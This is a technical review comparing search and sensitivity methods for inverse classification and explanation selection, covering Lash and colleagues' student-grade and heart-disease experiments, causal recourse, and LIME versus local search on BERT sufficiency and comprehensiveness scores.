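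Theorists have proved that crossover can help in this way on an artificial problem called Jump. Its solutions are strings of *n* bits, one of which is best, and the second-best strings all differ from it in *k* bits. An algorithm that only mutates has to flip exactly those *k* bits at once, which takes on the order of *nᵏ* evaluations. Crossing two different second-best strings can supply the missing bits. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), analyses of a standard genetic algorithm bound its time at about *nᵏ*⁻¹ evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about *n* times fewer than with mutation alone.

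Crossover needs variety, since two identical parents only produce copies of themselves. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) shows that on Jump, crossover and mutation together quickly create enough variety. But a population of 15 that breeds from its six best members could lose its variety quickly, and a trained classifier may not resemble Jump. The proofs therefore explain how crossover can help, but they don't establish that it helps in searches on patient or student data.

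*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that most methods for the related task of finding counterfactuals are still heuristics. For random forests, one alternative is OCEAN, a 2021 method that uses mixed-integer optimisation to find optimal counterfactuals for sets of trees. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) compares its own algorithm with both OCEAN and heuristic methods.

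### Earlier searches for inverse classification

Mannino and Koushik worked on the problem in 2000. Lash and colleagues base their hill climbing on this work, which they describe as a greedy search over continuous values. Mannino and Koushik's method assigned a penalty to each change, but it didn't limit the total penalty or exclude inputs that a person can't change. Dias, in *Publications about: inverse classification*, gives the subtitle of their paper as "A genetic algorithm approach", so the field has used both greedy and genetic search from early on.

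In *A Framework for Inverse Classification* (2009), Aggarwal, Chen and Han searched over sets of categories instead. A journal version, *The Inverse Classification Problem*, followed in 2010. In their problem, some inputs of a record are blank, such as which mailings to send to a customer, and the task is to fill them in so that the record falls into a desired class. They note that sensitivity analysis can solve this for a single input, but that combinations of inputs need a more sophisticated method. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blank inputs, so six inputs with five possible values each allow 15,625.

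Their algorithm starts with single values. It keeps those that are common enough in the training data and occur mostly in the desired class, then extends the surviving sets by one value at a time. Finally, it fills in the blanks from the sets that separate the classes best. This makes the search manageable but brings back the weakness of choosing one at a time. If two values indicate the desired class only when they occur together, the algorithm discards both in the first round and never tests the pair.

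Aggarwal and colleagues deleted values from four public data sets, used the algorithm to fill them in again, and had three other types of classifier predict the class of each record. Accuracy rose considerably in every case. However, the algorithm had used each record's true class to choose the values, so the increase is not surprising.

Chi, Street and colleagues (2012), in *Individualized patient-centered lifestyle recommendations*, searched over ten lifestyle variables, such as smoking and cholesterol intake, each divided into two to five levels. Because these allow about 2.3 million combinations but only 35 single changes per person, they tested all the single changes but used forward selection for combinations, adding at each step the best change given those already chosen.

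For 13,006 people, the best single change lowered the average predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 8% to 7.27%. Several changes together lowered it to 7.17%, so the single change achieved 88% of the reduction. For one patient, P48, nine changes lowered the risk from 9.55% to 7.65%, while losing weight, quitting smoking and eating less fat alone lowered it to 7.66%. These figures suggest that choosing changes one at a time, as forward selection does, is often sufficient, but this method can't measure the value of combinations it never tries. The classifier also predicted risk from a weighted average over all the training cases, which tends to smooth out interactions between features.

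In *10-year CVD Risk Prediction and Minimization via Inverse Classification*, Yang, Street and Robinson (2012) used the same kind of greedy search over lifestyle and medication variables to find sets of five changes. Lash and colleagues went back to continuous values in their three algorithms and added a budget.

### Unstable plans and needless changes

A random search can return a different plan each time, even for the same patient. *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations* (2023) measured the stability of several methods for explaining product recommendations. A genetic algorithm had stability scores of 0.175 on cell phones and 0.47 on CDs, lower than the 0.51 and 0.54 of another method that uses random numbers. The paper suggests random mutation and crossover as a likely cause, and points out that users may benefit from seeing different explanations.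 A patient may also like to choose from several plans, but only if they work about equally well.

The results also depend on settings. The genetic algorithm needs a population size, a number of rounds, a mutation rate, and the shares of plans to breed and carry over. LVP-BI needs none of these. Lash and colleagues chose the values after a brief exploration and used the same values with 6 changeable inputs as with 22.

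Search also tends to make more changes than necessary. The hybrid's plan for Patient 29 changes all 22 directly changeable inputs. Quadratic costs encourage this because small changes cost very little. At a price of 5, a change of 0.1 units costs 0.05. The search also compares whole plans, so a useless change can survive if the rest of the plan is good. Lash and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changes.

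*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) describes a genetic algorithm that favours short plans. It starts with plans that change only one input or one group of related inputs, trying 20 values for each group. It keeps the 100 best plans, and each later mutation changes one more group. Crossover combines all the changes of both parents, so a parent that removes only *a* and a parent that removes only *b* always produce a child that removes both. But both parents must first be among the 100 kept. With 22 groups there are 440 starting plans, and one whose change doesn't help by itself may be dropped. The preference for short plans therefore brings back some of the weakness of greedy choice. The search also still takes a lot of computation, since GeCo evaluates tens of thousands of candidates.

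CERTIFAI, another genetic algorithm, starts from cases that already receive the desired decision and tries to bring them closer to the original case. Schleich and Zhang found that the quality of its explanations depended heavily on which cases it started from.

### Exploiting the classifier's errors

A search for the lowest predicted probability will also find cases where the prediction is too low, and more runs give it more chances to find them. Suppose that all candidate plans are equally good, and that the classifier's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best-looking of 253 plans will then seem about 5.7 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 4,500 about 7.3 points better. The errors for similar plans are not independent, so these figures are probably too high.

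Some of these errors are easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues left out recommendations that lowered a person's predicted risk to zero, because they considered them unrealistic. LIRE, one of the heuristic methods that *Counterfactual Maps* compares, searches only regions of the input space that contain training data.

A more general safeguard is to evaluate the plan with a different model. Lash and colleagues use half of the data to train the classifier that guides the search, and divide the other half into ten parts. They change the cases in one part and judge the results with a model trained on the remaining nine. A plan that works only because of an accidental error in the first classifier is unlikely to do well with the second.

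This doesn't catch errors that both models learn from the same kind of data. Chi and colleagues also used held-out data to evaluate their recommendations, yet their system advised P48, who did not drink, to start drinking more than 9.43 grams of alcohol a day. Moderate drinkers are healthier than non-drinkers in observational data, but doctors don't recommend drinking more, because no randomised trials support it and alcohol is potentially addictive. The predicted benefit was also extremely small, and the system included the change only because its threshold for a worthwhile improvement was close to zero.

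## Sensitivity methods against heuristic search: grades and heart disease

In *Generalized Inverse Classification*, Lash and colleagues tested both sensitivity methods, LVP-FI and LVP-BI, and all three searches on the same cases with the same budgets. Only the searches worked on student grades. On heart disease, LVP-FI beat every other method, even though it accepts the first change that gives any improvement. Their companion paper, *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, compared a sensitivity method with projected gradient descent, and neither was consistently better.

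### The students and the patients

The five-way comparison used a random forest classifier, whose predicted probability is the share of trees that vote for the unwanted class. A forest has no usable gradient, so the comparison could not include projected gradient descent. All five methods used quadratic costs at 15 increasing budgets.

The student data describe 649 pupils in Portuguese language classes, and the unwanted class is a final grade of C or worse. Lash and colleagues discarded the two interim grades to make the task more realistic. A student can change six inputs directly:

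| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Less weekday drinking | 3 |
| Fewer absences | 5 |
| Less weekend drinking | 6 |
| Less time out with friends | 6 |
| More study time | 7 |
| Paid tutoring | 8 |

Four more inputs, including free time and the wish to go on to higher education, change only indirectly.

The heart data come from ARIC, a study that began in 1987 and recruited people aged 45 to 64 in four communities. The unwanted class covers heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary heart disease over the following ten years, including some suspected cases. Each patient has 110 inputs, of which 27 are fixed, 61 change indirectly and 22 can change directly. Most of the 22 are foods and nutrients, and the rest are alcohol, cigarettes and exercise. A specialist in cardiovascular disease guided this part of the work. The penalties for changing inputs range from 3 for eating more dark or grain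 bread to 10 for exercise. Smoking less has a penalty of 9, the same as eating less fish.

*Generalized Inverse Classification* reports 12,007 patients, while the companion paper reports 12,907. The larger figure is probably right, because an early version of the companion paper by Lash and colleagues reports 6,454 test patients, which is half of 12,907. To save computing time, the five-way comparison used only the 587 test patients who developed the disease and 587 randomly chosen ones who didn't. The paper gives the total as 1,164 instead of 1,174. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter for the results.

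### Scoring by a second model

Every reported probability comes from a second model, trained on different people from the model used to choose the plan. For the students, the first forest is trained on about 324 people and each second forest on about 292. In the companion paper, Lash and colleagues also refit *H*, the model of side effects, so a fall in blood glucose that only the first *H* predicted does not count in a plan's favor.

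These scores measure whether another model agrees that the changed person is at lower risk. Nobody in either data set followed a plan.

### Results with the random forest

| Method | Student grades | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| LVP-FI | unsuccessful | best |
| LVP-BI | unsuccessful | about level with the genetic algorithms |
| Hill climbing with local search | successful, slightly slower to improve | worst |
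| Genetic algorithm | successful | about level with LVP-BI |
| Genetic algorithm with local search | successful | about level with LVP-BI |

On student grades, the three searches lowered the average predicted probability of a poor grade from about 70% to 62% at a budget of 3. For Student 57, a randomly selected positive case, the genetic algorithm did best, lowering the probability from 70% to 50% at a budget of 5. The recommended changes were to study more, drink less on weekdays and go out less with friends.

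On heart disease, the average risk fell from about 50% to between 30% and 35% at a budget of 2, depending on the method. The best and worst methods differed by only about five percentage points, much less than the improvement they all achieved. LVP-FI did best on average, but another method can find a better plan for a particular patient. For Patient 29, the genetic algorithm with local search did best, lowering the risk from 55% to below 30% at the same budget.

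The starting figure of 50% is not the patients' ordinary risk. If the test half had 6,454 patients, about 9% of them (587) developed the disease. Choosing equal numbers of sick and healthy patients raises the average prediction, but a well-calibrated forest would still give most of the chosen patients, including many who later fell ill, a probability far below 50%. Training on balanced classes could produce predictions as high as these. Patient 29's 55% is better understood as a score on this forest's scale than as a 55% chance of disease.

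### The companion paper's sixteen experiments

The companion paper used two classifiers that have gradients. Logistic regression applies the logistic function to a linear score. A kernel support vector machine (SVM) scores a case by its similarity to selected training cases and can represent strongly curved boundaries. Lash and colleagues ran 16 experiments, covering every combination of two data sets, two classifiers, two optimisation methods and two kinds of bounds. They used the best-improvement version of the sensitivity method, and costs were linear.

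Hard-line bounds forbid changes in the direction that costs nothing, and elastic bounds allow them. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a present value of *xᵢ*, the limits are:

| | Hard-line | Elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases are free (*cᵢ*⁻ = 0) | *lowᵢ* = *xᵢ* | *lowᵢ* = min(0, *xᵢ*) |
| Increases are free (*cᵢ*⁺ = 0) | *highᵢ* = *xᵢ* | *highᵢ* = max(1, *xᵢ*) |

If eating fewer vegetables takes no effort and a patient's current vegetable intake is 0.4, hard-line bounds allow values from 0.4 to 1, and elastic bounds allow 0 to 1.

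The method with the lower average probability in each setting was:

| Data and bounds | Logistic regression | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Students, hard-line | sensitivity method | gradient descent |
| Students, elastic | sensitivity method | gradient descent |
| Heart disease, hard-line | sensitivity method | gradient descent |
| Heart disease, elastic | gradient descent | gradient descent |

The two student rows are one result, because the kind of bounds made no difference there. In the early version, Lash and colleagues explain that neither method found any benefit in moving an input in its free direction.

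On the heart data, elastic bounds clearly improved only one combination, logistic regression with gradient descent. Lash and colleagues advise caution about this improvement because the recommendations may contradict what their specialist considers beneficial. The advice is sound, because a second model that learned the same chance patterns would also predict a benefit from harmful changes.

Lash and colleagues suggest that simple optimisation may suit simple classifiers and that more complicated classifiers may need more complicated methods. For logistic regression, there is a mathematical reason to expect the sensitivity method to do well. If the score is linear with weights *wᵢ*, spending the whole budget *B* on input *i* in its helpful direction lowers the score by

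*B* × |*wᵢ*| / *cᵢ*

Dividing the budget among several inputs gives an average of such amounts, which can't exceed the largest of them. The best plan therefore puts the whole budget into the input with the largest effect per unit of cost, which the sensitivity method finds in its first round. The method's choices become less reliable when an input reaches its bound before the budget runs out, or when side effects through *H* are nonlinear.

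If this argument is right, gradient descent should have tied with the sensitivity method, because it should also find the best plan for a linear score. But gradient descent with logistic regression was the only combination that failed to improve student grades. Perhaps the steps were too small or too few, or the plans did not carry over to the second model. Either way, the sensitivity method's win reflects a weak run of gradient descent as much as the method's own strengths.

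Gradient descent's most striking individual result came with the kernel SVM, where Patient 15's predicted risk fell from 32% to 3%. With small budgets, the method increased dark or grain bread and reduced cigarettes. With larger ones, it also added fruit and vegetables, then less sodium, more fibre and finally nuts. For Student 135, it instead took each change as far as it could before starting the next, beginning with weekday drinking.

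### A result that changed between versions

Lash and colleagues posted the early version of the companion paper in May 2016. It used only the SVM, and the sensitivity method did badly. On student grades, the method produced no improvement when a linear model estimated the side effects, and very little when kernel regression did. For Patient 15, it stopped lowering the risk shortly after a budget of 1, while gradient descent kept lowering it.

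In the final version, the sensitivity method lowered the average probability on both data sets and with both classifiers. The two versions describe the method in nearly the same words and don't explain the change, so the cause may lie in the code, the settings or the preparation of the data. The sensitivity methods' failure on student grades with the random forest could have a similar cause, in which case we could conclude little from it about sensitivity methods in general.

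It is also unknown how close any of these plans came to the best possible one. Lash and colleagues tried BARON, a program that searches for a provably best solution, on a simpler form of the heart problem, but it had found no solution after 48 hours.

### Possible reasons for the opposite rankings

Lash and colleagues say that sensitivity methods may do better in some cases and heuristic search in others, and they leave the analysis to future work. The explanations below are inferences from the published results.

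The heart data may suit sensitivity methods because they offer more inputs with separate effects, and choosing one change at a time is safe when effects are additive. Because costs are quadratic, spreading a budget over more inputs also allows a larger total change. With a cost coefficient of 6 per input, a budget of 2 can move one input by 0.58 of its range. Spread evenly, the same budget can move 6 inputs by a total of 1.41 ranges, or 22 inputs by a total of 2.71.

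LVP may have benefited from this by accident. Its printed formula limits each push to *B*/*cᵢ*, which is 0.33 here. Under quadratic costs, a push of that size uses only a third of the budget and leaves the rest for other inputs. If every push helps and none reaches its bound, 22 pushes add up to 2.04, about three quarters of the maximum. But the formula also reaches about three quarters of the maximum with 6 inputs, so it can't explain why LVP failed on student grades.

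Missed combinations also can't easily explain that failure. Hill climbing also changes one input at a time and keeps only improvements, yet it did almost as well on student grades as the genetic algorithms, so useful single changes must have existed. It differs from LVP mainly in trying many changes of random size instead of one long push per input.

This difference could matter for a random forest, because its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. Paid tutoring is a yes-or-no input, so a tree that uses it will normally switch at 0.5. Moving a student without tutoring to 0.5 takes a budget of 8 × 0.5² = 2. But LVP's printed formula moves the input by only *B*/8, so it reaches 0.5 at a budget of 4, twice the budget needed. Larger budgets could instead move the input too far, because a push to the end of the range describes an unusual student, and the second forest has fewer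 than 300 students to learn from. These two problems could account for much of LVP's failure, but confirming this would require the first forest's predictions for each push.

LVP-FI's lead over LVP-BI on the heart data might come from its random order, which sometimes avoids a poor first step, as in the example with two redundant tests. But random choice alone is not enough to produce good results, since the searches also choose at random, with many more attempts, and hill climbing still came last.

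A third possibility is that weaker optimisation carries over better to the second model. LVP-FI examines few plans and accepts modest improvements, so it has fewer opportunities to exploit accidental errors in the first forest. This would explain why LVP-FI came first on the heart data, but it fits the rest of the ranking less well, since the genetic algorithm with local search used about three times as many model runs as hill climbing and did better. The student results are stronger evidence against this explanation. A forest trained on 324 students should contain more accidental errors than one trained on about 6,000 patients, so search should have done worse on student grades than on the heart data, but it won on student grades.

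This last explanation would be easy to test by comparing the methods on both forests. If search reaches lower probabilities than LVP-FI on the first forest but not on the second, overfitting is the reason. If LVP-FI already reaches lower probabilities on the first forest, the search itself is the reason. The published curves show only the second forest's probabilities.

### Limits of the comparison

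The student and heart data can show that the ranking varies, but not what it depends on, because they differ in the number of people, the number of changeable inputs, the type of inputs and the strength of the prediction. Removing some of the 22 changeable inputs from the heart data, while keeping the same patients and forest, would separate the effect of the number of changeable inputs from the other factors.

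The searches also used many times more model runs than the sensitivity methods, which makes LVP-FI's win on the heart data more impressive. On student grades, a sensitivity method with more runs, such as one that tries several lengths for each push, might have matched the searches.

The results appear as curves of average probability against budget, so the differences between methods are known only roughly. LVP-FI and the searches depend on random numbers, but the curves don't show how much their averages would vary if the experiment were repeated, so a gap of a few points between two methods could be partly luck. The individual plans give a somewhat flattering picture because the paper shows Student 57 and Patient 29 with whichever method worked best for them.

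In the companion paper, the two methods may also have had different budgets. The printed projection for gradient descent adds up the changes without multiplying them by their prices. If the code did the same, the limit on gradient descent was different from the limit on the sensitivity method.

There is no known replication by another group. Lash's *CV* lists later work on heart disease, but no repeat of the five-way comparison.

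### A lower prediction is not a lower risk

A more basic objection applies to all the methods. The classifier learned which people tend to develop heart disease, not what happens to people who change their habits. People who eat dark bread may differ from others in income, exercise or medical care. If those differences explain their better health, a patient who switches to dark bread will get a lower predicted risk but little or no benefit. The second model can't detect this, as the advice to P48 to start drinking showed.

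The limits on alcohol in the early companion paper have the same weakness. Lash and colleagues followed their specialist's advice that alcohol and exercise are best in moderation. To find the ideal amount of each, they divided the training patients into ten groups by level and chose the group with the lowest rate of disease. This gave 66.29 grams of alcohol and 9.55 hours of exercise a week. The limits allowed a plan to recommend more alcohol to a patient who drank less than the ideal amount.

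Lash and Street (2016), in *Realistic risk-mitigating recommendations via inverse classification*, argue that estimates based on a single examination exaggerate improvement because they treat every change as instantaneous. They used three successive ARIC examinations and predicted whether patients would develop disease by the next one, as about 2% did. When they scored a plan, they replaced inputs that patients can't change, such as age, with their values at the next examination. They also gave the classifier each patient's earlier predicted risk.

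When earlier risk was included, the starting predictions were lower and the plans improved them only slightly. Some of the large reductions in the other experiments may therefore reflect starting predictions that were too high. Revising the plan at the next examination lowered the average probability by only another 0.4%.

Lash and Street (2020), in *Personalized Cardiovascular Disease Risk Mitigation via Longitudinal Inverse Classification*, compared a single early plan with a plan they revised at the second examination. By the third examination, the average predicted risks were almost the same, which they take as support for acting early. But they obtained this result by inserting the recommended habits into later records and running the classifier again, so it shows how the model's predictions change with those habits and doesn't measure how patients respond to them.

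*Prophit* (Lash, Lin and Street, 2018) addresses the causal problem by analysing each recommended change as a medical researcher would analyse a treatment. Students choose their own study time, so those who study a lot may differ from the rest in other ways. Prophit uses the fixed inputs to predict how much each student studies, drinks or goes out. It then multiplies the student's actual value by a weight that is larger when the value is close to the prediction. A neural network learns from these weighted values, and gradient descent finds the plan. One version also penalises plans that move a student far from the predicted values.

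On the student data, the causal version achieved the largest predicted improvement at budgets of 1 to 3. At higher budgets, the ordinary non-causal method did better, but Lash, Lin and Street call its result unreliable. At a budget of 3, the causal version most often recommended less time out with friends, while the non-causal method most often recommended paid tutoring. The causal version suggested less time out to 167 students, and the non-causal method suggested it to 36.

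The correction changes the advice, but this does not show that the correction is right. Prophit assumes that the fixed inputs capture everything that affects both a student's habits and grades. It also assumes that, once these inputs are known, knowing one habit does not help predict another. That is hard to believe of weekday and weekend drinking, which it treats as separate habits. Its weighting also differs from standard methods, which give more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely, whereas Prophit shrinks unusual values towards zero. It still measures success as a difference between two predictions.

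The same problem arises in algorithmic recourse, the study of how people can reverse a model's unfavourable decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that some actions reverse the decision without improving the condition that the model is meant to predict. They require recommendations to improve that condition, and design the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act, so that a person who improves can also expect a better decision.

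This approach conflicts with a remark in the companion paper. Lash and colleagues write that inverse classification need not guard against people who game a classifier, since its purpose is to tell people how to reach the desired class. That is reasonable only if reaching the class brings the benefit; otherwise the recommendations are instructions for gaming. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) makes the same criticism of most existing recourse methods and proposes designing the classifier and the recommendations together. In its experiments, taking causes into account substantially reduced the incentive to game the classifier and made predictions more accurate.

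König and colleagues' guarantees depend on correct causal knowledge. For Patient 29, that would require knowing the separate effects of 22 foods and habits, many of which people tend to change together.

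## Choosing a set of inputs by adding, removing or searching

The plans for students and patients gave their inputs new values, but explaining why a classifier labelled a film review positive requires only a set of words. The task is to choose which inputs to keep or remove, without new values, bounds or penalties for changing inputs. A sensitivity method ranks the inputs and takes those at the top, while a search tries whole sets and keeps the best.

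### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers often judge a chosen set *K* by two scores, which DeYoung and colleagues defined for text in 2020:

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *K*)

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *K*)

Here *f* is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full case. A lower sufficiency score means the set is more sufficient, because the probability falls less when only the set remains. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the set should lower the probability a lot.

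The two scores can favour different sets. In the example with two redundant laboratory tests, *a* and *b*, and a weak separate sign, *c*, the best pair to keep is *a* and *c*. Together they preserve the full probability of 0.924, so their sufficiency is 0. The best pair to remove is *a* and *b*, which lowers the probability to 0.182 and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.742. Removing *a* and *c* gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.092.

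Larger sets score better almost automatically, so researchers fix the set's size or average over several sizes. Hase and colleagues average over sets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text's tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses one to five tokens for short texts and 1% to 5% for long ones. It also replaces the probability with its logarithm, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45.

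### Adding and removing one input at a time

Stepwise addition starts from an empty case and puts back the input that raises the probability most, then the next most useful one, and so on. Stepwise removal starts from the full case and takes out the input whose removal lowers the probability most. Both procedures leave the classifier unchanged. Pizarroso and colleagues describe older methods with similar names that rebuild the neural network after each step and record the change in its error. Rebuilding takes much more computation, and the results can depend on the order of the inputs and on how each network's training started.

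In the example, the first step already gives different rankings:

| Input | Probability with only this input | Probability without this input |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| *b* | 0.832 | 0.924 |
| *c* | 0.182 | 0.881 |

The empty case has a probability of 0.119, so the first step of addition ranks the inputs *a*, *b*, *c*. It ranks *b* above *c* because *b* is strong evidence by itself, but once *a* has been added, addition picks *c* next. Removal ranks the inputs *c*, *a*, *b*, because tests *a* and *b* each hide the loss of the other.

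Addition fails when inputs have an effect only together. Suppose the score used the smaller of the two tests instead of the larger, so that a high score needed both. Putting back *a* or *b* alone would leave the probability at 0.119, so addition would start with *c*. But removing either one would lower the probability from 0.891 to 0.182.

One remedy is to score adding and removing together. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a greedy search over image regions whose objective is the sum of a deletion score and an insertion score for the chosen regions. A simple version for the example takes the probability with only the chosen inputs and subtracts the probability without them. In the first step, this gives −0.010 for *a*, −0.092 for *b* and −0.699 for *c*, so the search picks *a*. In the second step, adding *b* gives 0.699 and adding *c* gives 0.092, so the search picks *b*.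 The same rule also selects both tests in the version of the example that needs them together.

It still looks only one step ahead. With a third redundant test, removing *a* and *b* would leave the probability unchanged, and the second choice would again be *c*.

Greedy search also becomes slow when there are many inputs. Ranking the 49 regions of a divided image means scoring 1,225 sets, and some objectives need more than one model run per set. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines the ideal ranking as the order that maximises

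*F*(*S*₁) + *F*(*S*₂) + … + *F*(*Sₙ*)

where *Sᵣ* contains the first *r* of the *n* inputs and *F* is the objective. A good ranking therefore has to be good at every length, and in practice the paper approximates it with greedy search or a faster variant.

Two recent methods reduce the computation needed. *PhaseWin* (2026) discards unpromising regions early and compares only the remaining candidates closely. *Less is More* (2025) presents LIMA, which needs at most 1,660 model runs for 49 regions, compared with up to 2,500 for standard greedy ranking. Some methods that use a fixed number of random removals need fewer runs than LIMA, and gradient methods can be faster when the analyst has access to the network. The paper doesn't claim that LIMA needs the least computation.

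### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, ranks inputs by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. It makes many copies of the case with random inputs removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and finds the linear model *m* that minimises

Σ*ᵢ* *π*(*x̃ᵢ*) [*m*(*x̃ᵢ*) − *f*(*x̃ᵢ*)]² + Ω(*m*)

Each *x̃ᵢ* is one altered copy. The weight *π* is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. Each input's coefficient in *m* is its attribution. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same kind of regression with different weights.

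Each copy lacks a different combination of inputs, so LIME can give redundant inputs nonzero coefficients. If LIME used all eight combinations in the example with equal weights and no penalty, the coefficients for the score would be 2.2 for *a*, 1.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. These equal the Shapley values because no interaction in the score involves more than two inputs.

### Search and LIME with limited model runs

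Hase and colleagues tested whether searching over sets gives better scores than ranking tokens. They used six data sets:

- SNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another
- BoolQ, on yes-or-no questions about a passage
- Evidence Inference, on the results of medical trials
- FEVER, on whether a document supports a claim
- MultiRC, on reading comprehension
- SST-2, on the sentiment of film reviews

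They explained 500 test cases from each data set. For each data set, they trained ten BERT models in the ordinary way and ten more on data that also included texts with tokens removed. They repeated part of the comparison with RoBERTa on SNLI and FEVER. When a document came with a question or claim, they removed tokens only from the document.

Each method could usually make 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model. The rankings came from LIME, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. The simplest search tried random sets of the required size and kept the best. Another method, Anchors, looks for a small set of inputs that almost always preserves the prediction when the rest vary.

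Hase and colleagues also introduced four searches of their own. The most successful, parallel local search, works as follows:

1. Start ten separate runs, each from a random set of the required size.
2. In each run, swap one kept token for one removed token. If any run has already tried the resulting set, keep swapping until a new set appears.
3. Score the new set, and move to it only if it is better than the current one.
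4. Stop when each run has scored 100 sets.

A run can get stuck at a set that no single swap improves, but using ten starting points makes it less likely that every run gets stuck at a poor set. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set early in the search, and found that accepting only improvements worked better.

For the models trained on texts with removed tokens, the scores in percentage points were:

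| Data set | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 | 75.34 | 84.63 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 | 36.25 | 31.62 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 | 33.97 | 26.48 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 | 22.06 | 18.84 | 24.07 |
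| MultiRC | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 | 28.57 | 22.19 | 26.96 |
| SST-2 | 5.92 | 2.70 | 2.68 | 45.75 | 48.98 | 49.25 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest leads over the second-best method were 5.4 points for sufficiency (on Evidence Inference) and 17 points for comprehensiveness (on BoolQ with ordinary models). LIME was the best ranking method, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons on the first five data sets. The results with RoBERTa were similar.

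Random search did well on short texts because there are few sets to try. An average SNLI text has about 24 tokens, which gives 276 ways to keep two tokens and 2,024 ways to keep three. For SST-2, Hase and colleagues chose the 500 shortest reviews so they could also test every set. Parallel local search found the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness, while LIME was about 3 to 4 points worse on both.

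Two of the new searches used gradients to choose their next step. One predicted which swap would help most, and the other adjusted keep-or-remove probabilities by gradient descent. Random search beat both in every comparison but one, where the swap search was ahead by 0.22 points. This is probably because the gradient estimates the effect of a slight change in how much the model attends to a token, whereas the search removes the token completely. Another search, which used 250 runs to compute LIME attributions and 750 to try sets in the order those attributions suggested, scored about the same as random search.

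The search methods had about four times as many model runs in total as LIME. They received 1,000 runs for each of the four set sizes because they had to start again for each size, while LIME used about 1,000 runs to produce a single ranking and took the top of it for all four sizes. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 250 search runs per size, so that both approaches used about 1,000 in total. Search then did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 8.

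Seven of LIME's eight wins were for comprehensiveness, and all eight were on the four data sets with longer texts. On FEVER with ordinary models, for example, LIME scored 33.86 for comprehensiveness, while parallel local search scored 25.81 with 250 runs per size and 37.72 with 1,000. Random search, at 29.13, also beat parallel local search with 250 runs. With that many runs, each of the ten local searches can score only 25 sets, which is very few for a document of nearly 300 tokens. LIME uses all its runs together to estimate every token's effect, so each run provides information about many tokens.

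The fairer comparison depends on what the user needs. The search can use all 1,000 runs if the user wants one set of a fixed size, but a ranking is better for someone who wants to move a slider and see sets of different sizes. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME for users who need many set sizes, have few model runs and care about comprehensiveness. Otherwise, they suggest parallel local search.

The number of runs also doesn't show how quickly a computer can process them. LIME took 2.5 hours to explain the 500 Evidence Inference texts at one set size, while parallel local search took 5, integrated gradients 11 and Anchors 17. The plain gradient took 2.5 minutes but scored much worse than the other methods.

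### A better score or a better explanation?

The negative sufficiency scores show that this kind of search favors sets that make the classifier more confident than the full text does. On Evidence Inference, the sets found by parallel local search raised its confidence by about 20 points. Such a set leaves out the evidence against the prediction, so it gives a one-sided picture of a case that the classifier found less clear from the full text.

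Some of the good scores also depended on unfamiliar inputs. On SNLI, random search reached a sufficiency, where lower is better, of −1.54 with ordinary models but 15.38 with models trained on texts with removed tokens. Hase and colleagues explain that sets that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the model has never seen texts with removed tokens. They advise against preferring ordinary models just because they seem easier to explain.

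In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) suggest that researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality could search directly for the explanation with the best score. Some existing methods already do this implicitly. For example, removing words one at a time is by definition the best method on any test of whether removing the top word changes the decision.

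Zhou and Shah looked for the ranking of a sentence's words that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both scores averaged over every length of the ranking, from no words to all of them. Sentences in their film reviews averaged 19 words, too many to test every order, so they used beam search. This search tries each word in first place and keeps the best 100 beginnings. It then extends each of these with every remaining word, keeps the best 100 again, and repeats until the rankings are complete. With a beam of one, it becomes a greedy search that judges addition and removal together. In the example, this greedy search finds the best ranking, *a*, *b*, *c*.

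On a RoBERTa classifier, beam search scored 0.720 in 4.37 seconds, while LIME scored 0.649 in 4.75 seconds. Even with a beam width of one, search scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds. LIME has no speed advantage here because the sentences are short.

A method that maximises a score might exploit the score's peculiarities, so Zhou and Shah ran further tests. In one, they removed words in ranked order and measured the share removed before the classifier changed its decision. In another, they randomised the reviews' labels, added or replaced words according to the new labels, and retrained the classifier. An accurate classifier then had to rely on those words, so the researchers could measure how many of them each method ranked at the top.

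| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Words removed before the decision changed | Precision, added sentence in both classes | Precision, added sentence in one class | Precision, replaced words in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
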